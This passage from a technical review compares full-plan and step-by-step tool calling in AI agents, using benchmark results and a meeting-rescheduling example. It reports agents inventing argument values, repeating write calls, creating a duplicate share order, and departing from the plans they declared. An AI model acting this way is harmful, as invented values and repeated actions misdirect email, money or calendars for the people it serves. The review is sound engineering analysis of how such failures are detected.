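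In 17 of the 20 pairs, the policies are less than four points apart. Full planning did better in two of the other three, both with Gemini-3-Flash (84.5% against 69.1% on GrailQA, and 74.9% against 57.7% on GraphQ). Step-by-step planning did better in the third, with Qwen3 on HotpotQA. GPT-4.1-mini also did a little better step by step on that dataset. HotpotQA's search tool takes a question in ordinary words, so seeing one answer may help a model word the next question.

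Step-by-step planning used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as full planning across all 20 pairs. The ratio was highest on KQA Pro, where the prompt describes 27 tools, and lower on HotpotQA, which has two. Full planning used more output tokens with every model except GPT-5-mini, but the output totals were small compared with the input.

Otani and colleagues used a regression on depth and breadth to test whether step-by-step planning gains an advantage on harder plans. They define breadth as the number of calls divided by the depth, so the meeting plan has a breadth of 5/4, or 1.25. Deeper and broader plans generally had lower accuracy under both policies. Of the 24 terms that measure whether depth or breadth hurt one policy more than the other, seven were statistically significant, and six of those showed more harm to step-by-step planning.

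They then made the tools harder to use. The knowledge-base tools stopped accepting near matches for field names, and the Wikipedia search returned one document instead of ten. The two policies usually lost a similar number of points. Gemini-3-Flash was again an exception. On HotpotQA, it lost 19.0 points when planning step by step and 6.5 with full planning.

Gemini's results seem partly due to its getting stuck in loops. Working step by step, it repeated a call with identical arguments on 29.3% of GrailQA questions and 35.8% of GraphQ questions. With full planning, the figures were 1.9% and zero. In one example, it had to find out whether John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert was also a writer and producer. After several failed searches about Schlesinger, the step-by-step planner sent the same search again. The full planner, which had to write out the rest of the plan after each error, moved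 on to Albert and made its queries more specific.

But repeating a call doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. When GPT-5-mini worked step by step, it repeated a call on 39.5% of the HotpotQA requests, but its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than with full planning. A developer could have the software refuse identical calls, but it would need to allow some, such as the second `find_room` call in the record of the meeting.

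The result is good evidence for questions of this kind, but it may not carry over to tasks like moving a meeting. The tools only read data, so a wrong call wasted time but changed nothing. The models wrote their calls in a custom JSON format because the providers' native tool-calling interfaces do not accept a full plan. The ten worked examples came from similar questions, and a developer with a new set of tools may not have such examples.

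The biggest limitation is that the full planner replanned only when a call returned no valid result. Suppose Dana had two meetings, `list_events` returned both, and the plan used the first, which was the wrong one. `update_event` would then move the wrong meeting and return "ok". This would be a silent failure, a wrong call that returns a normal-looking result instead of an error, so it would not trigger replanning. A step-by-step planner would at least have the `list_events` result showing both meetings before writing the `update_event` call.

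### Why a trained planner's lead is hard to interpret

In *Beyond ReAct*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025) report a much larger advantage for full planning. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to turn a request into a dependency graph, and had GPT-4o carry out the graph. They tested the pair on StableToolBench, a set of tasks for web APIs that uses stored and simulated responses so that results don't change when a service does. The pair completed 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4 working step by step with ReAct.

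The 11.6-point gap could come from the policy, the training or the executor, because the comparison changed all three at once. The planner was trained for this task, first on 3,000 example plans and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct graphs. GPT-4 had no such training. The executor, the model that makes the calls, was GPT-4o in one case and GPT-4 in the other.

Other results in the same table are mixed. GPT-4 reached 70.3% with a tree search, which tries a sequence of calls and backs up to try another if it fails. ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use APIs, allows a comparison of methods on one underlying model. It completed 36.2% with LLMCompiler, an earlier method that plans a graph of calls. The table has two entries for ToolLLaMA with ReAct, 37.9% and 25.3%, so full planning did either slightly worse or much better, depending on the entry.

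There is a stronger case for planning every call first on efficiency. Wei and colleagues' system needed an average of 2.29 inference steps per task. GPT-4 needed between 3.3 and 4.2 with ReAct, depending on the group of tasks, and between 5.9 and 18.1 with the tree search. Wei and colleagues' planner had only one attempt and could not replan, so a second attempt after visible errors might raise its score with few extra steps.

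### Step-by-step agents when tools fail

Reading every result should help most when tools are unreliable. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well step-by-step agents recover from tool failures. The benchmark has 327 shopping-service tasks and 1,665 tools, and every task takes at least five different calls. The agent cannot see the whole catalogue. At each turn it searches for tools, calls one it has found, or gives its answer, with a limit of 100 turns.

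The test then blocks tools that lie on a path to the solution, always leaving at least one path open. A blocked tool's replacement may return an explicit error, do a related but different job, or return a useless value without any error, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund.

With nothing blocked, the best of the ten models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, got 77.06% of the tasks right, and GPT-5.4 got 51.90%. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when one path was left, and to 11.36% when the only path left was the longest. Silent failures lowered accuracy more than explicit errors or misleading tools did for every model compared across the kinds of failure. Under silent failures, the environment rejected 12.0% of attempted calls because the agent had passed a bad value on to another call, compared with 9.7% under explicit errors.

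More time did not solve the problem. When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues had the software prompt it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models gained less than five points.

Even without blocking, in 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never made progress again. Agents often had the information to recover but did not use it. In the failed runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls.

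All the agents in PlanBench-XL worked step by step, so the test can't show whether planning every call first would have done better. It does show that a model can see every result and still miss a bad one. A plain program could catch a refund status of "tuna" if the schema listed the permitted values.

### Plans written as code

Unlike a list of calls with output references, a program can include a conditional step such as "try another time if no room is free". *ProgAgent* (2026) contrasts direct tool calling, where each call and its result go into the model's context, with programmatic tool calling, where the model writes code that makes the calls. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and can contain loops, branches and error handling.

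Suppose that Dana's colleague had written "Friday at 3 pm, or 4 pm if there's no room", and that `find_room` returns an empty `room_id` when every room is taken. The model could write this:

```python
dana = search_contacts(name="Dana Reyes")
event = list_events(attendee_id=dana["contact_id"])

for start, hour in [("2026-12-11T15:00", "3 pm"),
                    ("2026-12-11T16:00", "4 pm")]:
    room = find_room(start=start)
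    if room["room_id"]:
        result = update_event(event_id=event["event_id"],
                              start=start, room_id=room["room_id"])
        if result["status"] == "ok":
            send_email(to=dana["email"],
                       body=f"Our meeting is now on Friday 11 December at {hour}.")
        break
```

This is still full planning, since the model writes the whole program from the request alone, but the plan now covers a problem that would otherwise have needed a second invocation. The last `if` also expresses the order-only dependency by sending the email only if the update succeeded. The program cannot handle what the model didn't foresee, such as both rooms being taken. In that case, the model can read what the program printed and write another program, so step-by-step planning is also possible with programs.

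In *ProgAgent*'s version, intermediate results stay in the program's variables, and the model receives only what the code prints. If `list_events` returned a year of appointments, the program could pick out one without adding the rest to the model's context. The drawback is that the model may never receive a sign that something is wrong.

Code is also harder to check before it runs, because with loops and branches even the number of calls may depend on what the tools return. The programs in *Small agents should know what their tools do* are deliberately weaker, and the only link they allow between calls is that a later call can take a field from an earlier result. This restriction lets software work out which calls are redundant and which can safely be reordered.

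Current models can generally write calls as code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with ordinary JSON calls for 14 models on 309 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Code did as well as JSON or better for 11 of them. With code, GPT-5.6-Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 84.5% to 86.1%. The other three, all older or smaller models, did much worse with code. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0% because it wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, which crashed the program.

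Their separate test of chained calls is of limited use for studying planning because the tools were stand-ins that returned only the arguments they had received. To fill in the second call, the model had to work out the first call's result itself, which is possible for the area of a square but not for Dana's contact identifier. Code beat JSON for only six of the 14 models, lost for seven and tied for one. It did better on the longest chains, leading by 18.8 points on those of at least 12 calls. Code had a clearer advantage when a request needed many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out JSON calls when a request needed about 70, but made all 100 when it could write a script.

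### Running independent calls together

With a full plan, the software can run independent calls at the same time. If every call takes one second, the meeting plan takes four seconds to run instead of five. For calls of equal length, the largest possible speed-up is the plan's breadth, here 1.25, so running calls in parallel saves little time when a plan is mostly one chain.

A step-by-step planner has to decide which calls can go in the same turn. *TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 200 tasks that combine jobs such as web searches, maps and calendar checks. A language model judged how much of each task the agent completed.

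On the hard tasks, GPT-4o averaged 2.5 turns and 77 seconds and completed 45.08% of the work, while GLM-4.5 averaged 35 turns and 218 seconds and completed 64.72%. Because these are different models, the gap is weak evidence about scheduling, so Xu and colleagues also ran four models under both schedules. Making GLM-4.5 work strictly in sequence raised its completion rate from 63.1% to 71.8%. Sequential runs generally took more time and tokens; DeepSeek-R1's average time rose from 362 to 424 seconds.

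QwQ-32B misjudged which calls depended on others. It averaged 1.05 turns on the hard tasks, so it sent nearly all its calls at once, including calls that needed results from others, and it completed 29.36% of the work. In the meeting example, a model that sends `list_events` together with `search_contacts` must invent a `contact_id` because the search hasn't returned one yet.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make the mistake less often. Output references prevent it for data dependencies, because the software can't run `list_events` until it has a value for `$c1.contact_id`.

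### Do agents follow the plans they write?

Many agents combine the two policies. The model writes a plan first, then works step by step with that plan in its prompt, though nothing forces it to follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three open models followed their plans on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). The study counted a run as faithful if all the declared steps that its checker could score appeared in order, even with extra actions between them.

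| Tasks | Faithful runs, lowest to highest of three models |
|---|---|
| Household | 21.5% to 27.4% |
| Web, Mind2Web | 28.2% to 44.6% |
| Web, WebArena | 42.2% to 67.9% |
| Software repairs | 12.1% to 25.4% |

Models were less likely to follow longer plans. On the household tasks, they followed between 36.5% and 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, but only 4.8% to 21.4% of those with six or seven. The exact shares are uncertain because the automatic checker agreed only weakly with two human annotators (κ of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. It is often unclear whether a step like "look for the mug" has happened. API calls would be much easier to check because they have names and arguments.

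An agent can be right to leave its plan, because a result may have shown that the plan was wrong. Oota and colleagues also compared software that enforces a fixed plan with software that lets the model revise the remaining steps after each one. Revising had the higher average success rate in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task set, and the fixed plan in five. Revising did better with all three models on the household tasks, by between 3.5 and 11.2 points, but the fixed plan did better with two of the three on software repairs. These plans consist of broad steps rather than exact calls, but the results are some evidence that frequent revision isn't always better, even where the environment can respond unexpectedly.

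How closely an agent's API calls match its plan depends on what runs the calls. If a program executes the plan, it makes the listed calls. If the plan is only text in a model's prompt, the model may make different calls, so a grader who scores the plan may be scoring calls that never happened. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of the household plans, and its ratings barely correlated with success on individual tasks (at most 0.18).

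### Choosing a policy

Full planning with replanning is a sensible starting point when the request determines which calls are necessary, the schemas document the return fields, and tools return errors when they fail. It saves the most tokens when the tool descriptions are long. Step-by-step planning suits requests where the model must interpret a result before choosing the next call. For example, `list_events` might return two meetings, and the model would have to use the user's wording to choose between them.

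A model can still plan every call first when the catalogue is large, but it has to find the tools before it writes the plan. It can do this by searching step by step until every required parameter has a source. In PlanBench-XL, planning this way was not always safe, because a tool that looked right in the search might turn out to be broken.

Developers can also make full planning less vulnerable to silent failures without invoking the model after every call. They can attach a condition to a result, for example that `list_events` must return exactly one meeting, and have the software stop and request a new plan if the condition isn't met. These checks catch only problems the developers anticipated. To catch others, a model has to read the results, and Liu and colleagues' agents often missed the problem even after reading them.

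Under either policy, an agent should propose any call that cannot be undone and wait for the user to confirm it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* classifies sending an email as destructive, because the recipient may already have read it. It classifies moving an event as an ordinary write, because the user can move it back.

With full planning, the software can show the user every call before anything runs, but the user cannot check the email address because the plan lists it only as `$c1.email`. In the meeting example, the software can run the three lookups first, since none of them changes anything or depends on a later call. It can then stop and show the user the actual meeting, room, time (Friday at 3 pm) and email address (dana@example.com). The user can approve the two remaining calls together, and the software still sends the email only after the update succeeds.

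Replanning also risks repeating a call that already took effect. Repeating `update_event` after a timeout is harmless because the meeting ends up at the same time in the same room, but repeating `send_email` would send the message twice if the first call went through. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a finding by Li (2026) that frontier agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of test episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. The software should keep its own record of which calls may have taken effect, and check the mailbox's sent folder or ask the user before sending the email again.

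## How plans fail and how to find the first error

The reference plan for the meeting begins by looking Dana up with `search_contacts`. A model can skip that lookup or use `search_directory` instead. Either mistake puts wrong values into later calls, and only some of those calls will return an error.

### Two faulty plans

In the skipped-lookup plan, the model goes straight to the calendar and makes up the two values that `search_contacts` would have returned:

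```
s1  list_events(attendee_id = "dana_reyes")
s2  find_room(start = "2026-12-11T15:00")
s3  update_event(event_id = $s1.event_id,
                 start    = "2026-12-11T15:00",
                 room_id  = $s2.room_id)
s4  send_email(to   = "dana.reyes@example.com",
               body = "Our meeting is now on Friday 11 December at 3 pm.")
    after s3
```

The identifier and the email address are both invented arguments. Dana's identifier in the calendar is "ct_481", so `s1` will probably return an error, but that error reveals only the wrong identifier. If the model then corrects only the identifier, the meeting will move as it should, but the email will go to dana.reyes@example.com instead of Dana's actual address, dana@example.com, and `send_email` may still return "sent".

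In the wrong-lookup plan, the model does look Dana up, but in the company directory:

```
w1  search_directory(name = "Dana Reyes")
w2  list_events(attendee_id = $w1.employee_id)
w3  find_room(start = "2026-12-11T15:00")
w4  update_event(event_id = $w2.event_id,
                 start    = "2026-12-11T15:00",
                 room_id  = $w3.room_id)
w5  send_email(to   = $w1.email,
               body = "Our meeting is now on Friday 11 December at 3 pm.")
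    after w4
```

Whether `w2` fails visibly depends on how the two systems identify people. If the directory returns "em_305", the calendar has no such contact and returns an error. But suppose both systems use plain numbers, and Dana is contact 481 and employee 305. Contact 305 is somebody else, so `list_events` returns that person's meeting, and `update_event` moves it and returns "ok". Dana still gets an email about the change, because both lookups return the same address, but her own meeting hasn't moved.

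Other faults affect a single value or step:

| Fault | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Stale value | The user changes the time to 4 pm. The model finds a new room but books the one that was free at 3 pm. | A double booking, or an error |
| Wrong return field | `attendee_id = $c1.email` | An error, or no event |
| Missing step | No `send_email` | The meeting moves and Dana isn't told |
| Needless step | An extra `search_directory` whose result no call uses | One wasted call |

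A needless step is harmless only if it reads data. A second `send_email` would be a real mistake.

Models make errors like these with real APIs. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,670 requests and 1,228 web tools. Some models confused Spotify's search with YouTube Music's. Others picked a tool by its description without looking at its parameters. One model, asked about the airport in Zurich, also fetched the codes of every airport. Models did much worse when requests were vague. For requests whose calls were independent of each other, Claude 4 chose exactly the right tools for 84.6% of the explicit versions and 44.5% of the versions that only hinted at what the user wanted.

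### Four checks in a fixed order

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, introduced FuncBenchGen, a program that generates test tasks and puts every call through four checks. It labels a faulty call by the first check the call fails. Here are the checks applied to the call where each faulty plan first passes a bad value:

| Check | `s1`, skipped lookup | `w2`, wrong lookup |
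|---|---|---|
| Does the tool exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the number of inputs right? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the value known yet? | No. The user didn't give it and no call has returned it. | Yes. `w1` returned it. |
| Is the value correct? | | No. It identifies an employee. |

The answers for `w2` depend on how one reads the definitions. `w2` passes a value that an earlier call returned, so "incorrect value" seems the natural label. But the plan never obtained a contact identifier, so a stricter executor could stop `w2` at "not yet known". The boundary between these two labels is therefore less clear than exact percentages make it look.

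One mistake can also produce several faulty calls. In the skipped-lookup plan, the invented address in `s4` fails the same check as `s1`. If `s1` returned a different event instead of an error, `s3` would pass on a wrong value too.

The first three checks need only the written plan, the request and the schemas. The fourth requires the right answer, which a test generator has but a developer running a live assistant usually doesn't.

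None of the four checks tests for missing calls. A missing `search_contacts` shows up later, when `list_events` needs its result, but a missing `send_email` never does because no other call depends on it.

### What FuncBenchGen found

Maekawa and colleagues generate every task from scratch, so no model can have seen it in training. The functions have random names such as `func_yep`, and each returns one number. Their descriptions give only the type and subtype of each input and output. The model gets the functions, some starting values and the name of a target variable, and must work out which calls will compute that variable. A function given a wrong value returns a random number rather than an error, so passing a wrong value is always a silent failure.

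They varied the number of necessary calls, the longest chain among them, and the number and kind of distractors. The model worked step by step and could make up to twice the necessary number of calls. A run succeeded if the final number was right:

| Model | 5 calls needed | 10 calls needed | 20 calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
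| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

These models are from 2025 and current ones would do better, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the scores. Of GPT-5's 6,054 faulty calls, 79.6% used a value the model did not have yet and 20.4% used an incorrect one. Across all seven models tested, between 67% and 81% of faulty calls used a value not yet known. Hardly any calls named a nonexistent function or had the wrong number of inputs.

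*Agent Seer* (2026), which describes a system that writes test scenarios from tool specifications, found something similar with real tools. Among records with faulty arguments, the main fault was a wrong value in 223, a wrong type in 31 and a wrong parameter name in 11.

The random names may partly explain why nonexistent functions almost never appear, since a model can learn from its training data to expect a function called `place_order` but not one called `func_yep`. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined tests that removed a familiar function. In one, the small model xLAM-2-8b called `place_order` to buy shares, with fully correct arguments, even though the function was no longer on its list. When the function came back a turn later, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. Of 78 audited failures of this model, 92.3% involved calling an absent function.

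Distractors in FuncBenchGen hurt performance most when their types matched those of the necessary functions. Distractors without matching types had mixed effects, and GPT-5 did slightly better with them than with no distractors. The test is easier in one respect than using many real catalogues, because each value has a unique subtype that always identifies which function's output belongs in a parameter. The meeting example uses plain strings, which don't identify the right function.

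In FuncBenchGen, the shape of a task mattered as much as its size. On tasks that needed ten calls, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time when the other nine calls all fed the last one directly, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain had five to nine calls. FuncBenchGen measures depth by the links in the longest chain, so its depth figures are one lower than these call counts. With reasoning effort set to the minimum, GPT-5 solved fewer than 20% of five-call tasks in every setting that included distractors.

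### How errors compound

Suppose that every call has the same chance `p` of being right, regardless of the others, and that one wrong call ruins the run. A plan of `n` calls then succeeds with probability `p^n`, and GPT-5's scores imply these values of `p`:

```
 5 calls:  0.725^(1/5)  = 0.94
10 calls:  0.382^(1/10) = 0.91
20 calls:  0.150^(1/20) = 0.91
```

If GPT-5's per-call success rate on the five-call tasks had held, it would have solved about 53% of the ten-call tasks and 28% of the twenty-call tasks. It solved 38.2% and 15.0%. From ten calls to twenty, however, a constant per-call rate fits closely, since squaring 38.2% gives 14.6%.

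That fit shouldn't be taken too seriously. Each score averages easy and hard tasks, and for ten-call tasks, chain length alone moves the implied `p` from about 0.99 to below 0.89. GPT-5 could also recover from a bad call by making another, so `p` is not the share of its calls that were right. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

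Errors cluster in real runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Some of that ratio probably reflects hard tasks, which produce many errors of every kind. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Invalid actions were the most common errors, but most resulted from earlier faults in reasoning or planning.

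Accuracy can also fall as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This could happen because the record of the run gets longer or contains more mistakes.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, separated those two causes. At each step, the model received a number and had to choose the next tool by whether the number was odd or even, then copy the number into the call. In one condition, all the earlier calls in the prompt were correct. In the other, the model continued from its own calls, including any mistakes. These are the shares of correct calls for Llama-3.1-8B:

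| Calls in the chain | Correct history | The model's own history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% |

A longer history lowered this model's accuracy somewhat, but its own earlier mistakes lowered it far more. Stronger models had less trouble with such a simple task, and Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps.

Much of the apparent damage comes from the scoring, though. Once a model takes a wrong turn, the next tool returns a different number from the one in the reference. The model cannot work out the reference number, so exact comparison marks every later call wrong, as it did for all 869 calls that followed a mistake. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same runs and counted a call as correct if it continued properly from the number the model had. On that measure, an earlier mistake lowered later accuracy by about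 15% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% for ALLaM-2-7B, with wide margins of error. They attribute the rest of the apparent loss to reference numbers that the models could no longer reach. Neither model was good at the task to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B followed the odd-or-even rule only weakly, and ALLaM-2-7B tended to choose the opposite tool.

The wrong-lookup plan is similar. `w4` takes the right field from the right kind of call and moves the wrong meeting only because of what `w1` and `w2` did. A grader who counts `w2` and `w4` as separate mistakes makes the planner look worse than it is and has the developer looking for two errors when there is only one.

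Long plans can succeed if something stops errors from spreading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, cites a system that completed a million-step task by splitting it up and controlling errors locally. The review concludes that length alone does not explain reliability.

### DisasterBench and the first point of failure

If later errors are mostly consequences of the first, a count of first errors is a better guide to what to fix. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this idea. The benchmark has 26 real tools for disaster response, such as flood prediction and damage assessment from satellite images. Many of the tools are easy to confuse, such as one that detects objects in fog and another that detects them in low light.

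Each of the 233 tasks needs one to nine calls, 2.53 on average. Of these tasks, 35 need a single call, 166 need a chain of calls, and 32 need a plan that branches. The model reads the tool descriptions and a request that names no tools, then writes the whole plan as JSON. The plan is never executed, and it passes only if every tool, input, output and dependency is the same as in the reference plan.

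Chen and colleagues tested 14 models with five prompting methods:

| Method | How the model arrives at the plan | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Writes only the plan | 44.9% |
| Chain of thought | Reasons in text first | 51.4% |
| Tree of thought | Writes several candidates and votes on them | 46.9% |
| Reasoning via planning | Searches a tree of partial plans and scores them | 41.2% |
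| ReAct | Alternates thoughts and actions, and imagines the results | 54.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 73.39%, with tree of thought. GPT-5.4 ranged from 54.08% with direct prompting to 65.67% with reasoning via planning. Small models did best with ReAct, perhaps because they could not judge partial plans well enough for search to help. Ministral-3B, for example, scored 36.91% with ReAct and 3.86% with reasoning via planning.

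To find the first error, a program compares each failed plan with its reference step by step. At each step it compares the step number, then the tool, the inputs and outputs, and finally the dependencies. It stops at the first difference and names the failure after that difference. It compares the plans' lengths only if it finds no difference in the steps that both plans have.

Across the 8,523 failed plans, the first error was a wrong tool in 48.8%, a wrong parameter binding in 35.8% and a structural fault in 15.4%. Parameter binding covers inputs, outputs and references to earlier steps. Structural faults were mostly extra steps at the end of a plan, and output in the wrong format was extremely rare. Only with reasoning via planning were parameter errors more common than wrong tools, at 50.1% of failures against 32.2%, and 11.1% of that method's failed plans stopped too early.

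Accuracy fell steeply as the number of steps grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect when one call was enough, but got only 53% to 61% of four-call plans right, depending on the method. The same success rate on every call cannot explain this drop, because the four-call scores imply a rate of 0.85 to 0.88 per call, while the single-call scores imply a rate close to 1. Longer plans evidently add difficulties, such as passing the right output to a later call. The benchmark has only three tasks with five or more steps, so it provides little evidence about plans longer than four.

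Chain-of-thought prompting helped most models, but DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 57.94% with direct prompting to 36.05% with chain of thought. The share of its failures that began with a parameter error rose from 32.7% to 76.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to conflicting instructions to reason freely and to write strict JSON. When they repeated the test once with the API's JSON mode on, the score rose to 62.23%, so the model could still plan but had trouble writing the plan in the required format.

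The published counts suggest that some of the drop comes from a simpler fault, wrongly numbered steps, which the program counts as parameter errors. With chain of thought, 114 of DeepSeek's plans had a parameter error as their first error, but only 12 of its failed plans had the right tools in correctly numbered steps. With direct prompting, the figures were 32 and 24. Plans that number their steps from 1 instead of 0 would produce this pattern. Anyone who uses such error labels should read a few of the failed plans before deciding what went wrong.

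### Why the two studies rank errors differently

Choosing the wrong tool is the most common failure in DisasterBench, but FuncBenchGen has no such category. FuncBenchGen counts a call to a distractor with valid inputs as irrelevant and records an error only when the model passes a bad value to a necessary function. In the wrong-lookup plan, DisasterBench's method would find a wrong tool at `w1`, while FuncBenchGen would record no error until the bad value at `w2`.

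FuncBenchGen also counts every faulty call, so a run with ten counts ten times as much as a run with one, whereas DisasterBench counts each failed plan once. On FuncBenchGen, Gemini-2.5-Flash usually stopped early and made only 235 faulty calls in total, while GPT-5-mini made 13,180.

The two benchmarks also differ in their tools. FuncBenchGen's function names mean nothing and its types are exact, so the hard part is keeping track of values. DisasterBench's tools have meaningful names and overlapping purposes, which makes choosing between them harder. Values are easier to track in DisasterBench because its prompts allow each step to depend on at most one earlier step, whereas `update_event` in the meeting plan depends on two. A developer with a few distinct tools and long chains should expect errors more like FuncBenchGen's, and one with many similar tools should expect errors more like DisasterBench's.

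DisasterBench's labels also depend on having a single reference plan. Here is what its method would report for five versions of the meeting plan:

| Plan | Label | What is actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped lookup | Wrong tool at step 1 | A step is missing |
| Wrong lookup | Wrong tool at step 1 | The tool is wrong |
| Reference plan with `find_room` first | Wrong tool at step 1 | Nothing |
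| Reference plan with a needless `search_directory` first | Wrong tool at step 1 | A step is unnecessary |
| Reference plan without `send_email` | Stopped early | A step is missing |

The method gives four different situations the same label, and one of them is a correct plan. It identifies a missing or extra step only when it comes at the end of the plan. Chen and colleagues treat the order as fixed because later steps use earlier outputs. That is right for their 166 chains, but independent steps in a branching plan can usually run in either order. Some "wrong" tools may also be acceptable alternatives, since the requests don't name tools and the tools overlap. Two rounds of expert review should have removed many ambiguous tasks, but nobody can say how many remain without running the plans. The 48.8% is therefore better read as the share of plans whose first difference from the reference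 was a tool.

### Finding the first error without a reference plan

A program can also look for the first call that could not run. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, replay an agent's calls in order and check each one against the current state of the environment. The tool has to be available, the arguments have to fit the schema, any value from an earlier call has to exist, and the environment has to accept the change. If `T` is the number of calls, then:

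```
first-error depth = the smallest k for which call k cannot run
                  = T + 1 if every call can run
```

Any valid order gets full marks, so a plan loses no marks for putting `find_room` first. In one example, an agent tries to delete a contact by passing a phone number as the contact identifier. Both are strings, but no contact has that identifier, so the environment rejects the call. The agent then searches by phone number, gets the identifier and deletes the contact. The task succeeds, with a first-error depth of 1.

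Such repairs turn out to be common. These are GPT-5.4's results on 200 conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard:

| Method | Every call could run | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 69% | 61% |
| The model writes a plan but need not follow it | 78% | 78% |
| The plan guides the agent | 47% | 94% |
| The plan guides the agent after a second model has checked it | 94% | 94% |

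An agent with an unchecked plan completed nearly every task, but more than half of its runs included a call that could not execute. A test of only the final result would rate the last two methods equally. The difference between them matters when a failed call costs money or alerts a person.

Checking did not help on all tasks. On ToolSandbox, a second set of 200 tasks, it again raised the share of clean runs, from 48% to 94%, but the share of tasks GPT-5.4 completed fell from 69% to 63%. Rezaeian and colleagues found no consistent advantage on airline and retail tasks. In a paired test on these tasks, the checker changed the share of clean runs by 0.6 percentage points, within the margin of error, and used about 40,700 more tokens. They suggest that plans written in advance become outdated when the customer keeps adding information.

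The fact that a plan runs is only weak evidence that it uses the right values. If the directory and the calendar both use plain numbers, every call in the wrong-lookup plan can run, so its first-error depth is 6, the same as the reference plan's. To catch the mistake, a checker has to look at where the value came from and what it stands for.

Checking whether an argument can be traced to a source works well for identifiers, which a model should copy exactly, and badly for dates and message texts. *CAST* (2026) has a language model flag any argument that it cannot trace to a user message or a tool's output, and its prompt tells the model to flag anything uncertain. This test would catch both invented values in the skipped-lookup plan. A model that applied it literally might also flag `"2026-12-11T15:00"`, because the user wrote "Friday at 3 pm" and today's date came from the application. *Judges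 Follow the Reference* (2026) points out more generally that a correct value is not always a copy of text the judge can see.

Some first errors also do no lasting harm. The rejected phone number, for example, only delayed the deletion. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs with human labels, defines the root of a failure as the earliest decisive error that remains unrepaired at the end. This root error is more useful for debugging a failed run, while first-error depth is better for measuring how cleanly an agent works. Finding the first mistake in a long run is hard even for strong models. In Rahman and colleagues' test, the best of six frontier models identified it in 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

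### Failures of more recent models

Failure analyses lag behind model releases, and most of those from autumn 2026 cover models from earlier in the year. *RecToolBench* (2026) examined GPT-5.4 on its recommendation tasks with vague requests. In 54.1% of the cases, the model broke a dependency, for instance by calling a tool before it had the information the tool needed. FuncBenchGen also found this to be the most common error in models a year older. In 53.6% of the *RecToolBench* cases, the model made plausible calls but missed the right item. A case could have both faults.

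*EmailBench* (2026) shows that error messages are a poor guide to whether an agent has done an office task, such as moving a meeting, correctly. A Claude Sonnet model made 1,170 calls and only four returned an error, yet it passed far fewer of the scenarios than such a low error rate would suggest. Calls that return normally can still use the wrong filter or carry out an action nobody asked for.

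*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested newer models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. After a call failed, the model received an error message that explained the cause and, in some versions, suggested a next step. Some suggestions were right, such as calling `ticket_login` first. Others named the wrong tool or a command the agent could not run. Messages written for human developers did the most harm to the most capable agents, so using a stronger model does not eliminate failures caused by a tool's misleading error messages.

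### Matching the remedy to the error

Maekawa and colleagues tried a simple remedy for errors involving values not yet known. They had each function return its own result along with every value the model had found so far. This added no new information, but it raised GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks from 62.5% to 81.3%. Most other models improved too, though Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3 changed little or got slightly worse. In the meeting example, `list_events` would return the event along with a reminder that `contact_id` is "ct_481". A developer can add this with a small wrapper around the tools. The reminder also repeats any wrong values, so it should include each value's field name and the call that returned it.

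Training is another way to reduce invented arguments. *SAP* (2026) generates training conversations and labels every argument with its source, such as the output of a particular earlier call. It runs each call before keeping the conversation.

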